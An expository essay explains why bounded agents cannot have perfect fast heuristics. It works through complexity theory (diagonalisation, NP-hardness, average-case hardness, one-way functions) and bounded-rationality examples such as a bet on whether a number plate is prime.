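# Limits on Fast Heuristics: Why No Bounded Agent Has Perfect Ones, and What Can Still Be Guaranteed

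## What is a fast heuristic, and what would make one perfect?

A heuristic is a method for answering a general kind of question within a fixed time limit, at the risk of giving a wrong answer or none. Examples include a doctor's rule of thumb for chest pain and the routine a navigation system uses to choose a route in a second or two. More reliable procedures exist in both cases, but they take too long.

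Two fields bear on how good such methods can be. Computational complexity theory studies the time, memory and randomness needed to solve problems. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the efficiency of a computation matters philosophically as well as practically, with consequences for the nature of mathematical knowledge and for economic rationality. The other field, the theory of bounded rationality, starts from the limits of real agents.

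The economist Herbert Simon set out the programme of bounded rationality in 1955. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he criticised the economic theory in which an agent has complete information about the available options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and can solve the resulting optimisation problem. Simon wanted to replace this agent with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. His best-known suggestion was satisficing, which means searching until you find an option that is good enough, then stopping.

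Philosophers have since disagreed over whether such limits should change the standard of good reasoning. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Christopher Cherniak's example of the rule against holding inconsistent beliefs. A brute-force check of only 140 logically independent beliefs has to go through about 1.4 × 10^42 cases, which would take an extremely fast computer 20 billion years. (The cases are the 2^140 ways to mark each belief true or false. The encyclopedia calls them pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) A defender of the ideal can reply that consistency remains the target and that better reasoners check more of their beliefs. Even if that is right, it doesn't help an agent with an hour to spare decide which checks to run.

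### A wager on a number plate

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) opens with a bet. A car with the number plate 7614829 passes a pedestrian and a friend. The friend claims that the number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) and offers the pedestrian odds of 10 to 1 against its being prime. The friend is not unusually good at arithmetic and has almost certainly never seen the car before, so the claim is a guess. The pedestrian cannot work out mentally whether the number is prime either, but can do some easier calculations.

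The prime number theorem gives a starting point. Near a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Here ln N is about 15.8, so roughly 6% of numbers of this size are prime. That figure includes the even numbers, none of which is prime at this size. Since half of all numbers are odd, the chance doubles once the pedestrian notices that the last digit is 9. The same digit rules out divisibility by 5, which a fifth of all numbers have, so the chance goes up by a factor of 5/4. The digits add up to 37, which 3 does not divide, and this brings a further factor of 3/2. Altogether:

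(1 / ln 7614829) × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.06 × 3.75 ≈ 22%

Kosoy rounds the first term to 0.06; without rounding, the result is closer to 24%. At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking if the chance of a prime exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. The pedestrian accepts and loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

The bet was still sound. Roughly 24% of numbers about this size that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime, and someone who took the same bet on every such plate would come out well ahead. More arithmetic would have made the pedestrian more confident for a while. Division by 7 leaves a remainder, which raises the estimate to about 28%. If the pedestrian tried all 57 primes below 271 and updated the estimate each time, it would climb above 60%, then fall to zero at the next division because 271 divides the number.

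The pedestrian has all the facts, since the digits on the plate determine the answer, and lacks only the computation. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because its axioms imply that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. Under this assumption, the probability of "7614829 is prime" must be either 0 or 1.

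Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, saw this difficulty. In a 1967 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage suspected but could not prove that building the cost of thinking into the theory would lead to paradox. His worry is understandable, because deciding how long to think also takes thought.

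MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, avoids the regress with a simplification common in this field. The analyst fixes a budget in advance and looks for the best method that stays within it, but the analyst's own search has no limit. MacFie concedes that this is untrue of any real analyst but assumes it anyway, because modeling the analyst's own uncertainty would restart the regress. Kosoy also fixes a budget, and treats a probability such as 22% as an approximate solution to a problem. The quality of the solution depends on how well such numbers predict the answers.

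### Instances, budgets and hard problems

If "Is 7614829 prime?" were the only question that mattered, a program that just prints "no" would be a perfect heuristic, because it is instantaneous and correct. MacFie concludes that one can judge a method only over a set of questions. Complexity theory therefore works with problems, such as "Is this number prime?", and calls each question an instance. A problem usually has infinitely many instances. The instances that matter here are those that some known procedure, however slow, is certain to settle. The claim "There are no odd perfect numbers" is different, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take to resolve, or whether it can be resolved at all.

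The length of an instance is the number of symbols needed to write it down, and the budget is the number of computing steps allowed, usually as a function of that length. A method's worst-case running time is the largest number of steps it takes on any instance of a given length. The obvious way to test whether a number is prime is to divide it by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to its square root. This takes about 2,760 divisions for a prime close to 7614829. A prime of n digits takes up to 10^(n/2) divisions, so every two extra digits multiply the work by ten, and no computer could finish at 100 digits.

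Long addition behaves very differently. Adding two n-digit numbers takes about n column sums, and long multiplication takes about n² small steps. Methods like these run in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of the instance's length bounds the number of steps. Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for "fast", but it is a rough one, since a method that takes n^100 steps qualifies and is useless. People still use it largely because whether a method qualifies depends little on the type of computer, and because a fast method that calls another fast method as a subroutine still counts as fast.

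The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time method answers correctly on every instance. Primality is in P, as Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed in 2002 by finding a polynomial-time test that never errs. The pedestrian therefore had trouble with it only because they had little time and computed slowly, whereas other problems seem to be hard for everyone.

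Many of these lie in the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a polynomial-time method can check. "Is this number composite?" is a simple example. Anyone given the factor 271 can confirm with one division that 7614829 is composite. The travelling-salesman problem is more typical. Given a list of places, the distances between them and a limit, it asks whether some round trip visits every place and stays within the limit. A suitable route certifies a "yes", but no comparably short certificate is known for a "no". Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Checking that length only requires adding up the distances, but proving that no shorter tour exists took researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent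 of about 85 years of work by a single computer.

Complexity theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions, which are fast translations that turn each instance of one problem into an instance of the other with the same answer. For example, we might want to know whether a road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once and uses only the roads shown. We can turn this into a travelling-salesman problem by assigning a distance of 1 to every two towns that a road joins directly and a distance of 2 to every other pair. We then ask whether some round trip visits every town exactly once and has a total length no greater than the number of towns. A round trip of n towns has n legs, so its length is at most n exactly when every leg follows a road. Any fast method for the travelling-salesman problem therefore also gives a fast method for the road-map problem.

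A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-complete. If a polynomial-time method solved every instance of it correctly, every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed new algorithms for 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, that would refute a well-known conjecture about how slow such algorithms must be. An algorithm could do that and still take longer than polynomial time. In November, both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that researchers have regarded this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for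 P versus NP. Eurasia Review notes that neither announcement resolves P versus NP itself.

### Four meanings of "perfect"

With these terms in hand, the claim that a fast heuristic is perfect can mean several different things.

- It is right on every instance. For a yes-or-no problem and a polynomial budget, such a heuristic exists only if the problem is in P.
- It is right on almost every instance. "Almost every" has no meaning until someone says how instances arise, so this version needs a distributional problem, which is a problem together with a probability distribution over its instances. In a strict version, the probability of error must be negligible: as instances get longer it must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n², and every other inverse power of the length.
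- No other heuristic with the same kind of budget beats it. In symbols, error(H) ≤ error(H′) + ε(n) for every rival H′, where ε(n) is a negligible allowance. This says nothing about how large the error is. If no fast method can do better than a coin toss on some problem, the coin toss is unbeatable.
- It always chooses the best heuristic from a set. Here the object under test is a selector, the part of an agent that decides which method to use on the instance at hand. Trial division exposes a number with a small factor almost at once and is hopeless on a product of two large primes, for which other methods do better. A perfect selector would know which to use each time.

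A heuristic that is right on every instance is also right on almost every instance under any distribution. If a heuristic is right on almost every instance, no other heuristic can beat it by more than a negligible margin. Neither converse holds, so proving that the strongest standard is impossible to meet does not rule out meeting the weaker ones. Choosing the best heuristic from a set is a separate matter, because even a perfect selector will give bad answers if every heuristic in the set is bad.

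The distribution matters even for heuristics that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. MacFie points out that if we judge these heuristics by their worst instance, the best policy is to answer 50% every time, unless the problem can be solved exactly within the budget. A heuristic that ever puts more than 50% on the wrong answer has a larger worst error than one that always says 50%, and a heuristic that always puts more than 50% on the right answer has solved the problem. By this measure the pedestrian's 22% is no better than 50%, although it is plainly a better guide for betting on number plates, a difference that averaging the error over a distribution captures.

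Each meaning of "perfect" needs its own test, and the tests follow below in the order of the list.

### Guarantees that fall short of perfection

An agent that cannot have a perfect heuristic may still have a universal guarantee, which means it will do nearly as well as every competitor in a stated class without knowing in advance which of them is best. The guarantee is universal only within that class.

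Suppose an agent has three methods for finding a factor of a composite number and cannot tell beforehand which will be quickest. It can run one step of each in turn and stop when any of them produces a factor, which it can confirm with a single division. If the quickest method alone would have needed a million steps, taking turns needs at most three million, plus the time for the check.

Every guarantee of this kind has three parts. The comparison class is the set of competitors it covers, here the three methods. The permitted loss is how much worse the agent may do than the best of them. Here it is a factor of three in running time; in other settings it is a number of extra mistakes or a sum of money. The third part is the resources the agent uses to meet the guarantee, such as the memory that holds three half-finished calculations.

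Rotating among a thousand methods extends the promise to far more competitors, but it also permits a thousandfold slowdown and requires room for a thousand calculations. The promise is also purely relative. If every one of the thousand methods would take a century, the agent can satisfy the promise and still not find a factor within anyone's lifetime.

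## Why can no fast heuristic be right every time?

Primality turned out to have a fast method that never errs. Other problems have no such method, and mathematicians can prove this for some of them without knowing whether P equals NP. The proof constructs a problem for which every heuristic with a given time limit fails on at least one input.

### The diagonal problem

A heuristic that runs on a computer is a program, and a program is text. The heuristic can therefore receive its own text as input, just as a spell-checker can check the file that contains its own code.

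Fix a budget, say n² steps on an input of n symbols. An instance of the diagonal problem is any text x, and the following procedure determines the correct answer:

1. Read x as a program. If x is not a valid program, the answer is "no".
2. Otherwise, run the program on the input x for n² steps, where n is the length of x.
3. If the program answers "no" within that time, the correct answer is "yes". If it answers "yes", or has not answered when the time runs out, the correct answer is "no".

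Every instance has a definite answer, and the procedure always finds it. Now suppose someone claims that a heuristic H solves the diagonal problem in at most n² steps. Let h be the text of H, and give H the instance h. If H answers "no", the correct answer is "yes". If H answers "yes" or gives no answer, the correct answer is "no". So H fails on h in every case, and the argument uses no fact about H except its step limit.

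Adding a line to H that gives the right answer on h doesn't solve the problem, because the result is a new program that fails on its own text. No finite list of exceptions is enough either, because H fails on infinitely many inputs. Anyone can pad a program with comments that don't change what it does, and H fails on each padded version of its own text for the same reason that it fails on h.

Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, gave a version of this argument for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. They listed all the sequences that some machine can print within a given time limit. If a machine on their list missed a deadline, they had it print zeros from then on. They then described a machine that prints the opposite of the first sequence's first digit, then the opposite of the second sequence's second digit, and so on down the list. This sequence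 differs from every sequence on the list, so no machine can print it within the limit, although a machine with more time can.

### How much more time it takes

The three-step procedure must sometimes take more than n² steps. If it never did, it would be a heuristic within the budget, and it would fail on its own text. Simulation takes the extra time, because for each step of the program x the simulator has to look up an instruction, carry it out and update a counter.

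In Hartmanis and Stearns's version, the larger budget had to outgrow the square of the smaller one. A year later Stearns and F. C. Hennie found a more efficient simulator, which reduced the gap to a logarithmic factor. The result is the time hierarchy theorem:

For every time-constructible budget f(n), there is a yes-or-no problem that can be solved in O(f(n) log f(n)) steps but not in o(f(n)) steps.

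Here O(f(n) log f(n)) means at most a constant multiple of f(n) log f(n), and o(f(n)) means a number of steps whose ratio to f(n) approaches zero as n grows. A budget f(n) is time-constructible if a machine can count off f(n) steps in exactly that time, and so use it as a clock. Ordinary budgets such as n², n^100 and 2^n all qualify. The theorem needs some such condition because Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently showed that, for some contrived budgets, even an enormous increase in time doesn't let a machine solve any new problems.

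With f(n) = 2^n, the theorem gives a problem that can be solved in roughly n × 2^n steps but not in polynomial time, so no fast heuristic is right on every instance of it. The theorem also applies inside P, where some problems can be solved in n^5000 steps but not in n^4999. An agent whose budget is a fixed power of the instance's length will therefore fail on some problems that officially count as easy.

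Faster hardware doesn't change this. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a machine can pack two symbols into one and do two operations in one. Repeating this gives a speed-up by any constant factor, so in their model, time limits of n² and 1,000n² let machines compute exactly the same sequences.

### Predicting a system that contains the predictor

An agent can run into the diagonal problem when it predicts its surroundings. Suppose it has one minute to predict whether a lamp will be on at noon. A small computer controls the lamp and stores a copy of the agent's prediction method and a full description of itself. Before noon, the computer runs the copy on the question "Will this lamp be on at noon?" and sets the lamp to the opposite of the copy's prediction. Even if the agent knows every detail of the computer, its prediction will be wrong.

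Giving a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't solve the problem. The controller could turn the lamp on exactly when the copy gives a probability below 50% that the lamp will be on. The agent would then always give the actual outcome a probability of 50% or less.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems agents face when they are part of the world they reason about, gives a similar example without computers. Someone wants to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. The survey also considers agents that predict each other by running each other's programs. The first agent runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

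If both sides have a time limit, the one with more time has the advantage. The lamp's controller succeeds because it can let the copy run for its full minute and still act before noon. If the controller had only a few seconds, the agent could simulate it from start to finish and predict the lamp correctly, while the controller would have to stop the copy before it reached an answer. A copy of the agent in the system also isn't enough to cause an error. If the controller did whatever the copy predicted, the agent would be right whichever answer it gave.

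Randomness partly solves this problem, because an agent that decides by tossing a coin whose result the controller cannot see or reproduce will be right about half the time. Similarly, in the game-theoretic solution to rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each move with probability 1/3, which leaves the opponent no pattern to exploit. *Embedded Agency* also describes reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that can answer questions about machines that consult the same device. They avoid contradiction by answering at random whenever a definite answer would make itself false. However, the rational agents that researchers have modelled with these oracles need unlimited processing power, so the oracles don't help an agent with limited processing power.

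### Consistency, inference and planning

The diagonal problem is artificial, and few agents will ever need to solve it. For the tasks that agents do face, the main evidence that no fast heuristic is always right comes from NP-hardness, and that evidence depends on the assumption that P differs from NP.

The truth table for the 140 beliefs from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has 1.4 × 10^42 rows, but its size only rules out checking it row by row. If every belief has the form "A or B", where A and B are simple statements or their negations, a fast method can settle whether the beliefs are consistent without using the table, even if the table is just as large. The method follows chains of consequences. For example, if A is false, B must be true, which may force C to be true, and so on.

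This shortcut fails once beliefs can have three alternatives, as in "A or B or C". Checking whether they are consistent is then the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no fast method can check every set of such beliefs correctly.

Replacing firm beliefs with probabilities doesn't make the task easier. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which and a table of probabilities for each. Inference means computing the probability that one variable has a given value, given the observed values of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. The reason is that inference can be used to check whether beliefs are consistent. Each simple statement becomes a fair coin toss, and further variables compute whether all the beliefs are true. The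 probability that they are all true is the share of truth-table rows that satisfy them, so it is above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent.

An agent might settle for a rough probability. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that this is NP-hard too, for any fixed margin of error below 1/2. Suppose that a fast method always came within 0.4 of the true probability. An agent could use it to look for a row that satisfies all its beliefs:

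1. Ask for the probability that the first statement is true, given that all the beliefs are true.
2. If the estimate is above 0.5, the true probability is above 0.1, so some satisfying row makes the statement true. Mark it true.
3. If the estimate is 0.5 or less, the true probability is at most 0.9, so some satisfying row makes the statement false. Mark it false.
4. Keep that choice fixed and do the same for the next statement, until every statement has a mark.

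If the beliefs are consistent, the finished row satisfies them all, which the agent can quickly confirm. If they are inconsistent, no row will pass that check. A crude estimate is therefore enough to decide consistency. The difficulty comes from the condition "given that all the beliefs are true". Without it, an agent could simulate the network a few thousand times and count how often an event occurs, which usually gives its probability to within a couple of percentage points. But if the condition holds in only one simulation out of 10^40, the agent must discard almost every simulation.

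Planning looks harder still. A planning problem consists of some facts about the world, a set of actions with preconditions and effects, and a goal. The task is to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. Even the shortest such sequence can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, n discs require 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a million for 20 discs, so the plan is not a short certificate. Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a machine can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. These problems include everything in NP, so a fast method for planning would prove that P equals NP.

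Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, use complexity theory to criticise the standard economic model of choice, in which people maximise expected utility. Ten goods make 1,024 possible bundles, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items. Finding the most valuable bundle a shopper can afford is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Defenders of the model often reply that people only choose *as if* they maximised utility, without doing the calculation. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that someone whose choices always match the solution has solved the problem, however they did it. That is right if "always" covers every possible instance, but a shopper could pick the best bundle on every trip of their life without having a method that works in general.

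The results in this part of the argument assume that P does not equal NP, an assumption the hierarchy theorem doesn't need. If P equals NP, a fast method can check the consistency of any set of beliefs without error. Exact inference and general planning might still have no fast method, since both may be harder than anything in NP. The diagonal argument is unlikely to prove the assumption. Stockmeyer and Meyer explain in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem* that the argument works for problems that can efficiently encode arbitrary exponential-time computations, which NP-complete problems don't seem able to do. When their article appeared in 2002, nobody had proved that any problem in NP needs more than about three logic gates per bit of input.

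### Does this matter in practice?

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, claims that complexity theory "does not say anything practical about the bounds on AI (or human) capabilities". It argues that the theory mostly describes how fully general methods behave as instances grow without limit. An agent might be able to exploit a regularity in a particular instance, make do with an approximate or randomised answer, or avoid the problem altogether. The post notes that people design engines and computer processors, although trying one design after another might never have produced them. In the comments, the author accepts that some codes will probably defeat even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would stop it from getting what it wants.

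Much of this objection is correct. Researchers solved the Swedish tour exactly even though the travelling-salesman problem is NP-complete, and NP-hardness doesn't rule that out. But the objection combines a point about size with one about worst cases, and the two need different answers.

A limit might apply only to instances too large for anyone to encounter. Stockmeyer and Meyer tested this possibility on one natural problem, deciding whether sentences in a logical language called WS1S are true. WS1S can express statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them, such as "For every finite set of whole numbers, some whole number is larger than all its members". A procedure for this problem has existed since about 1960. In 1972 Meyer proved, without assuming that P differs from NP, that no procedure can decide every sentence of length n within 2^n steps, or 2^(2^n), or any other fixed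 tower of exponentials.

That result was about inputs of unlimited size. Stockmeyer and Meyer then proved that a circuit that can decide every sentence of at most 610 symbols must contain more than 10^125 gates, each of which combines two bits into one. They estimated that the known universe has room for at most 10^125 protons, even packed tightly together.

Stockmeyer and Meyer's proof is related to the diagonal argument and is easiest to follow for sentences of 614 symbols. There are more functions that turn 445 bits into a yes or a no than there are circuits with 2^435 gates (about 10^131), so some function needs a larger circuit. Let f₀ be the first such function in some fixed order. For each string x of 445 bits, a WS1S sentence of 614 symbols can express the claim that f₀ answers "yes" to x. A circuit that decides all such sentences could be used to compute f₀ by adding a small circuit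 that writes x into the sentence, so the deciding circuit must be enormous too. Stockmeyer and Meyer compare this to the Berry paradox, in which the eighteen-syllable phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" names that very integer.

Randomness doesn't help here. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed that a circuit that tosses coins and only has to be right with probability 2/3 on each sentence still needs more than 10^125 gates for sentences of 614 symbols. They had not proved a concrete bound for quantum circuits, but they saw no serious obstacle to proving one for sentences thousands of symbols long.

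An agent that keeps meeting the same few thousand questions can store the answers and be right every time. Stockmeyer and Meyer note that a machine with a complete table of answers built in could decide any finite problem as fast as it reads the input. They therefore counted gates instead of steps, because storing the table takes gates too. Their language has 63 symbols, which makes more than 10^1097 strings of length 610, and their bound also applies to every compressed form of the table. If a problem has infinitely many instances, a finite table only moves the failures to instances outside it. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that changing finitely many digits of a sequence never changes the time limits within which a machine can print it.

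An agent might also be given a separate circuit for each instance length, prepared in advance with however much computation that takes. The hierarchy theorem doesn't exclude this, because it applies to a single program that handles every length. For WS1S, the number of gates needed provably grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, so small circuits cannot exist. For exponential-time problems in general, the question is open. Atserias, Buss and Müller describe as a conjecture the claim that even NEXP, which includes all of these problems, contains a problem that no polynomial-size circuits solve. They proved that the conjecture cannot be refuted in a relatively strong formal theory of arithmetic, and suggest this is the best evidence for it so far.

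Stockmeyer and Meyer's theorem is still about worst cases. It implies only that every circuit with fewer gates than their bound gets at least one short sentence wrong. They could strengthen it slightly, because a circuit that errs on a few sentences can be corrected by adding a table of the right answers. A circuit that errs on at most 10^121 of the sentences of length 610 therefore still needs at least 10^124 gates. But 10^121 is a negligible share of the sentences of that length, and they wrote that it was "wide open" whether fast methods must fail on any fixed share of them.

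The diagonal problem has the same weakness. In most programming languages, very few random strings of symbols are valid programs, and the correct answer for an invalid string is "no". A heuristic that answers "no" to everything is therefore right on almost all instances. It fails only on programs that answer "no" when given their own text, including the heuristic itself. Proving that fast heuristics must fail often, rather than on at least one instance, requires a theory of average-case hardness.

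## Can a fast heuristic be right in almost every case?

An agent can live with a heuristic that fails on one contrived text in a billion. How often a heuristic fails depends on how its instances arise, so complexity theorists study distributional problems. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, survey this theory, whose foundations Leonid Levin laid in a two-page paper in 1986. They use two standards of success, each with a permitted failure rate δ:

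- A heuristic with error δ gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ on an instance drawn from the distribution.
- An errorless heuristic never gives a wrong answer, but it may say "don't know" with probability at most δ.

An errorless heuristic becomes one that may err if it guesses instead of saying "don't know". Turning a heuristic that may err into an errorless one is much harder. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of deciding whether a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and 1,000n clauses is satisfiable. A fixed assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)^(1000n), or about 10^(−58n). There are only 2^n assignments, so the formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable, and a program that always answers "no" is almost always right.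 An errorless heuristic must establish that the formula isn't one of the rare satisfiable ones before it answers "no". Nobody knows whether a fast method can do this for most such formulas, and a 2002 conjecture by Uriel Feige implies that none can.

Levin also had to decide what "fast on average" means. The obvious definition uses the expected number of steps, and it breaks down easily. Suppose a method takes n² steps on every n-bit instance except one, on which it takes 2^n. If all instances are equally likely, the expected number of steps is about n² + 1. Now run the same method on a computer that needs the square of the number of steps. The expected number is now above 2^n, although the method still finishes quickly on every instance but one. Levin's definition, in an equivalent form, requires that for some polynomial p and some constant c > 0,

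Pr[the method takes more than T steps] ≤ p(n) / T^c

for every T. Squaring the number of steps only halves c, so the choice of computer no longer matters. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that a problem has a method of this kind exactly when it has an errorless heuristic that reaches any failure rate δ in time polynomial in n/δ. To get the heuristic, stop the method when its time is up and say "don't know". To get the method, run the heuristic with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, until it answers.

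### When simple instances are the likely ones

The diagonal problem was easy on average because random text is almost never a valid program. That reason no longer applies when instances are drawn from the universal distribution, which heavily favours those with a simple description. It gives each string x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while most strings of a million bits have none much shorter than themselves.

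Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992 that under this distribution, the average running time of any method that always halts is of the same order as its worst-case running time. A short program can find the slowest instance of length n by running the method on every instance of that length and picking the one that took longest. The slowest instance therefore has a description only a fixed number of bits longer than a description of n. This gives it at least a fixed share c of the probability that belongs to length n, so the average time is at least c times the worst.

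A similar argument works for errors. Bogdanov and Trevisan present Li and Vitányi's proof that if a fast heuristic for a decidable problem errs with probability at most 1/n³ under the universal distribution, it errs on only finitely many instances. For each length n at which the heuristic errs, a short program can find the first instance it gets wrong. That instance's complexity is at most log n + 2 log log n plus a constant, so its probability is at least a constant times 1/(n (log n)²). This exceeds 1/n³ for large n, so the heuristic makes no errors beyond some length. A table can correct the finitely many errors that remain, which puts the problem in P. The diagonal problem is not in P, so no fast heuristic can keep its error on that problem below 1/n³ under this distribution.

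The theorem restricts heuristics less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the share c depends on the method and can be tiny. If finding the slowest instance adds 1,000 bits to the description, c may be as small as 2^(−1000), and the average could be 10^301 times smaller than the worst case. Second, Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and no program with a time limit can draw instances with exactly these probabilities.

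Researchers therefore usually restrict the theory to samplable distributions, those that a fast randomised program can generate. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention the argument that any distribution found in nature should be samplable. The restricted theory has a counterpart of NP-completeness. A standard example of a complete problem is the bounded halting problem, which asks whether some certificate would make a given program accept a given input within t steps. If a fast heuristic succeeds on almost all random instances of this problem, then for every problem in NP and every samplable distribution, some fast heuristic succeeds on almost all instances. Levin proved the first theorem of this kind in his 1986 paper, for a random tiling problem and for distributions whose cumulative probabilities a fast program can compute. He and Russell Impagliazzo extended the result to all samplable distributions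 in 1990.

An ordinary reduction isn't enough for this, because it might turn common instances of one problem into very rare instances of the other, where a heuristic is allowed to fail. To avoid this, the reduction to bounded halting first compresses each instance, giving common instances short codes and rare ones long codes, so that the codes look nearly like random strings.

### Five possible worlds

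Nobody knows whether such a heuristic exists. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with everything proved so far:

- **Algorithmica.** P equals NP, or something equally useful is true, and fast methods solve every instance of every NP problem.
- **Heuristica.** Some NP problems have hard instances, but no fast process produces them with more than a small probability.
- **Pessiland.** Some NP problem is hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist.
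- **Minicrypt.** One-way functions exist, which is enough for secret-key encryption and digital signatures, but public-key encryption is impossible.
- **Cryptomania.** Public-key encryption is possible, so two people who have never met can agree on a secret over an open line.

In Algorithmica and Heuristica, fast heuristics handle almost all the NP instances that anyone could generate in practice. In each of the other three worlds, they fail on some problem. Impagliazzo illustrated the difference with a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss with questions he cannot answer. In Heuristica, the teacher would need a very long time to find such a question. In Pessiland, the teacher can find one easily but cannot answer it either. In Minicrypt, the teacher can produce a hard question along with its answer.

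Most complexity theorists believe that one-way functions exist, and online commerce depends on public-key encryption, so they expect that we live in Cryptomania. A proof is a long way off, because even after proving that P differs from NP, researchers would still have to rule out Heuristica by showing that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average.

The natural approach is a reduction that solves any 3-SAT instance by querying a heuristic that is right only on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that this cannot work if the reduction chooses all its queries in advance, unless NP and coNP (the class of complements of NP problems) are equal when programs may use advice, a short string that depends only on the size of the instance. Few people expect them to be equal. The result leaves open reductions that choose each query based on earlier answers, or that inspect the heuristic's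 code.

In 2021, Shuichi Hirahara made the first significant progress in a long time. His theorem concerns the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP to questions with several layers, such as "Is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move that wins?" He proved that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each can be solved in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps in the worst case. That is fewer than the 2^n steps of brute force, but still far more than polynomial.

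Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, proved that ruling out Heuristica for the hierarchy, which is an easier target than NP itself, is equivalent to proving that the answer to a question about compression is yes. Suppose a fast method can tell strings that a short program prints within t steps from strings that need a noticeably longer program even when the time limit rises to some fixed power of t. The question is whether a fast method can still tell the two kinds of string apart when the limit rises only from t to t plus a polynomial in the string's length. The programs here may call a subroutine that solves problems in the hierarchy.

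Goldberg and colleagues also found an obstacle to a proof. They constructed an imaginary subroutine that would make the first compression problem easy but leave the second one hard if every machine could call it. A successful proof therefore has to use facts about computation that would fail if machines could call that subroutine. The diagonal argument doesn't use such facts, because it works whatever subroutines machines can call.

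### Questions on which nothing fast beats a coin toss

A one-way function is easy to compute, but no fast randomised method can invert it, meaning find any input that gives the observed output, on more than a negligible share of inputs. Multiplying two large random primes is the best-known candidate. With pencil and paper, 271 × 28099 takes a minute, while factoring 7614829 by trial division takes 58 divisions by successive primes. When the primes have several hundred digits, no known method on an ordinary computer can factor their product in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could, so cryptographers have turned to other candidates.

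In 1996 Miklós Ajtai used lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to construct one-way functions. These functions are hard to invert on average if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Nobody has found such a link between worst and average cases for NP as a whole. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that these lattice problems are not known to be NP-complete, and that they belong to both NP and coNP, which NP-complete problems probably don't.

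A heuristic that fails to recover the whole input might still recover most of it. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed in 1989 that every one-way function also hides a single yes-or-no fact almost completely. Let x be the secret input, written in bits, and let r be a random string of the same length. The hidden fact, called a hard-core bit, is whether the number of positions where x and r both have a 1 is odd or even. For x = 1011 and r = 0110 there is one such position, so the number is odd. Given f(x) and r, no fast method can guess the hard-core bit correctly with probability noticeably above one half.

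The proof shows how to turn a good guesser of this bit into a method that inverts f. If the guesser is always right, we can query it on some r and then on the same r with its fifth bit flipped. The two outputs differ exactly when the fifth bit of x is 1, so two queries for each position reveal all of x. If the guesser is right 90% of the time, both outputs are right at least 80% of the time, and a majority vote over many random choices of r gives the correct bit.

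At 51% accuracy the votes become useless, because the two answers may both be right only 2% of the time. The inverter therefore avoids asking half of the questions. It picks a few random strings and guesses whether their counts are odd or even. Combining those strings in every possible way (adding them bit by bit, without carrying) produces many more strings whose answers follow from the guesses. If x has 1,000 bits, the vote needs around 10 million strings, and guesses for 24 are enough to supply them. The inverter tries all 2^24 (about 17 million) possible sets of guesses and checks each resulting x by computing f.

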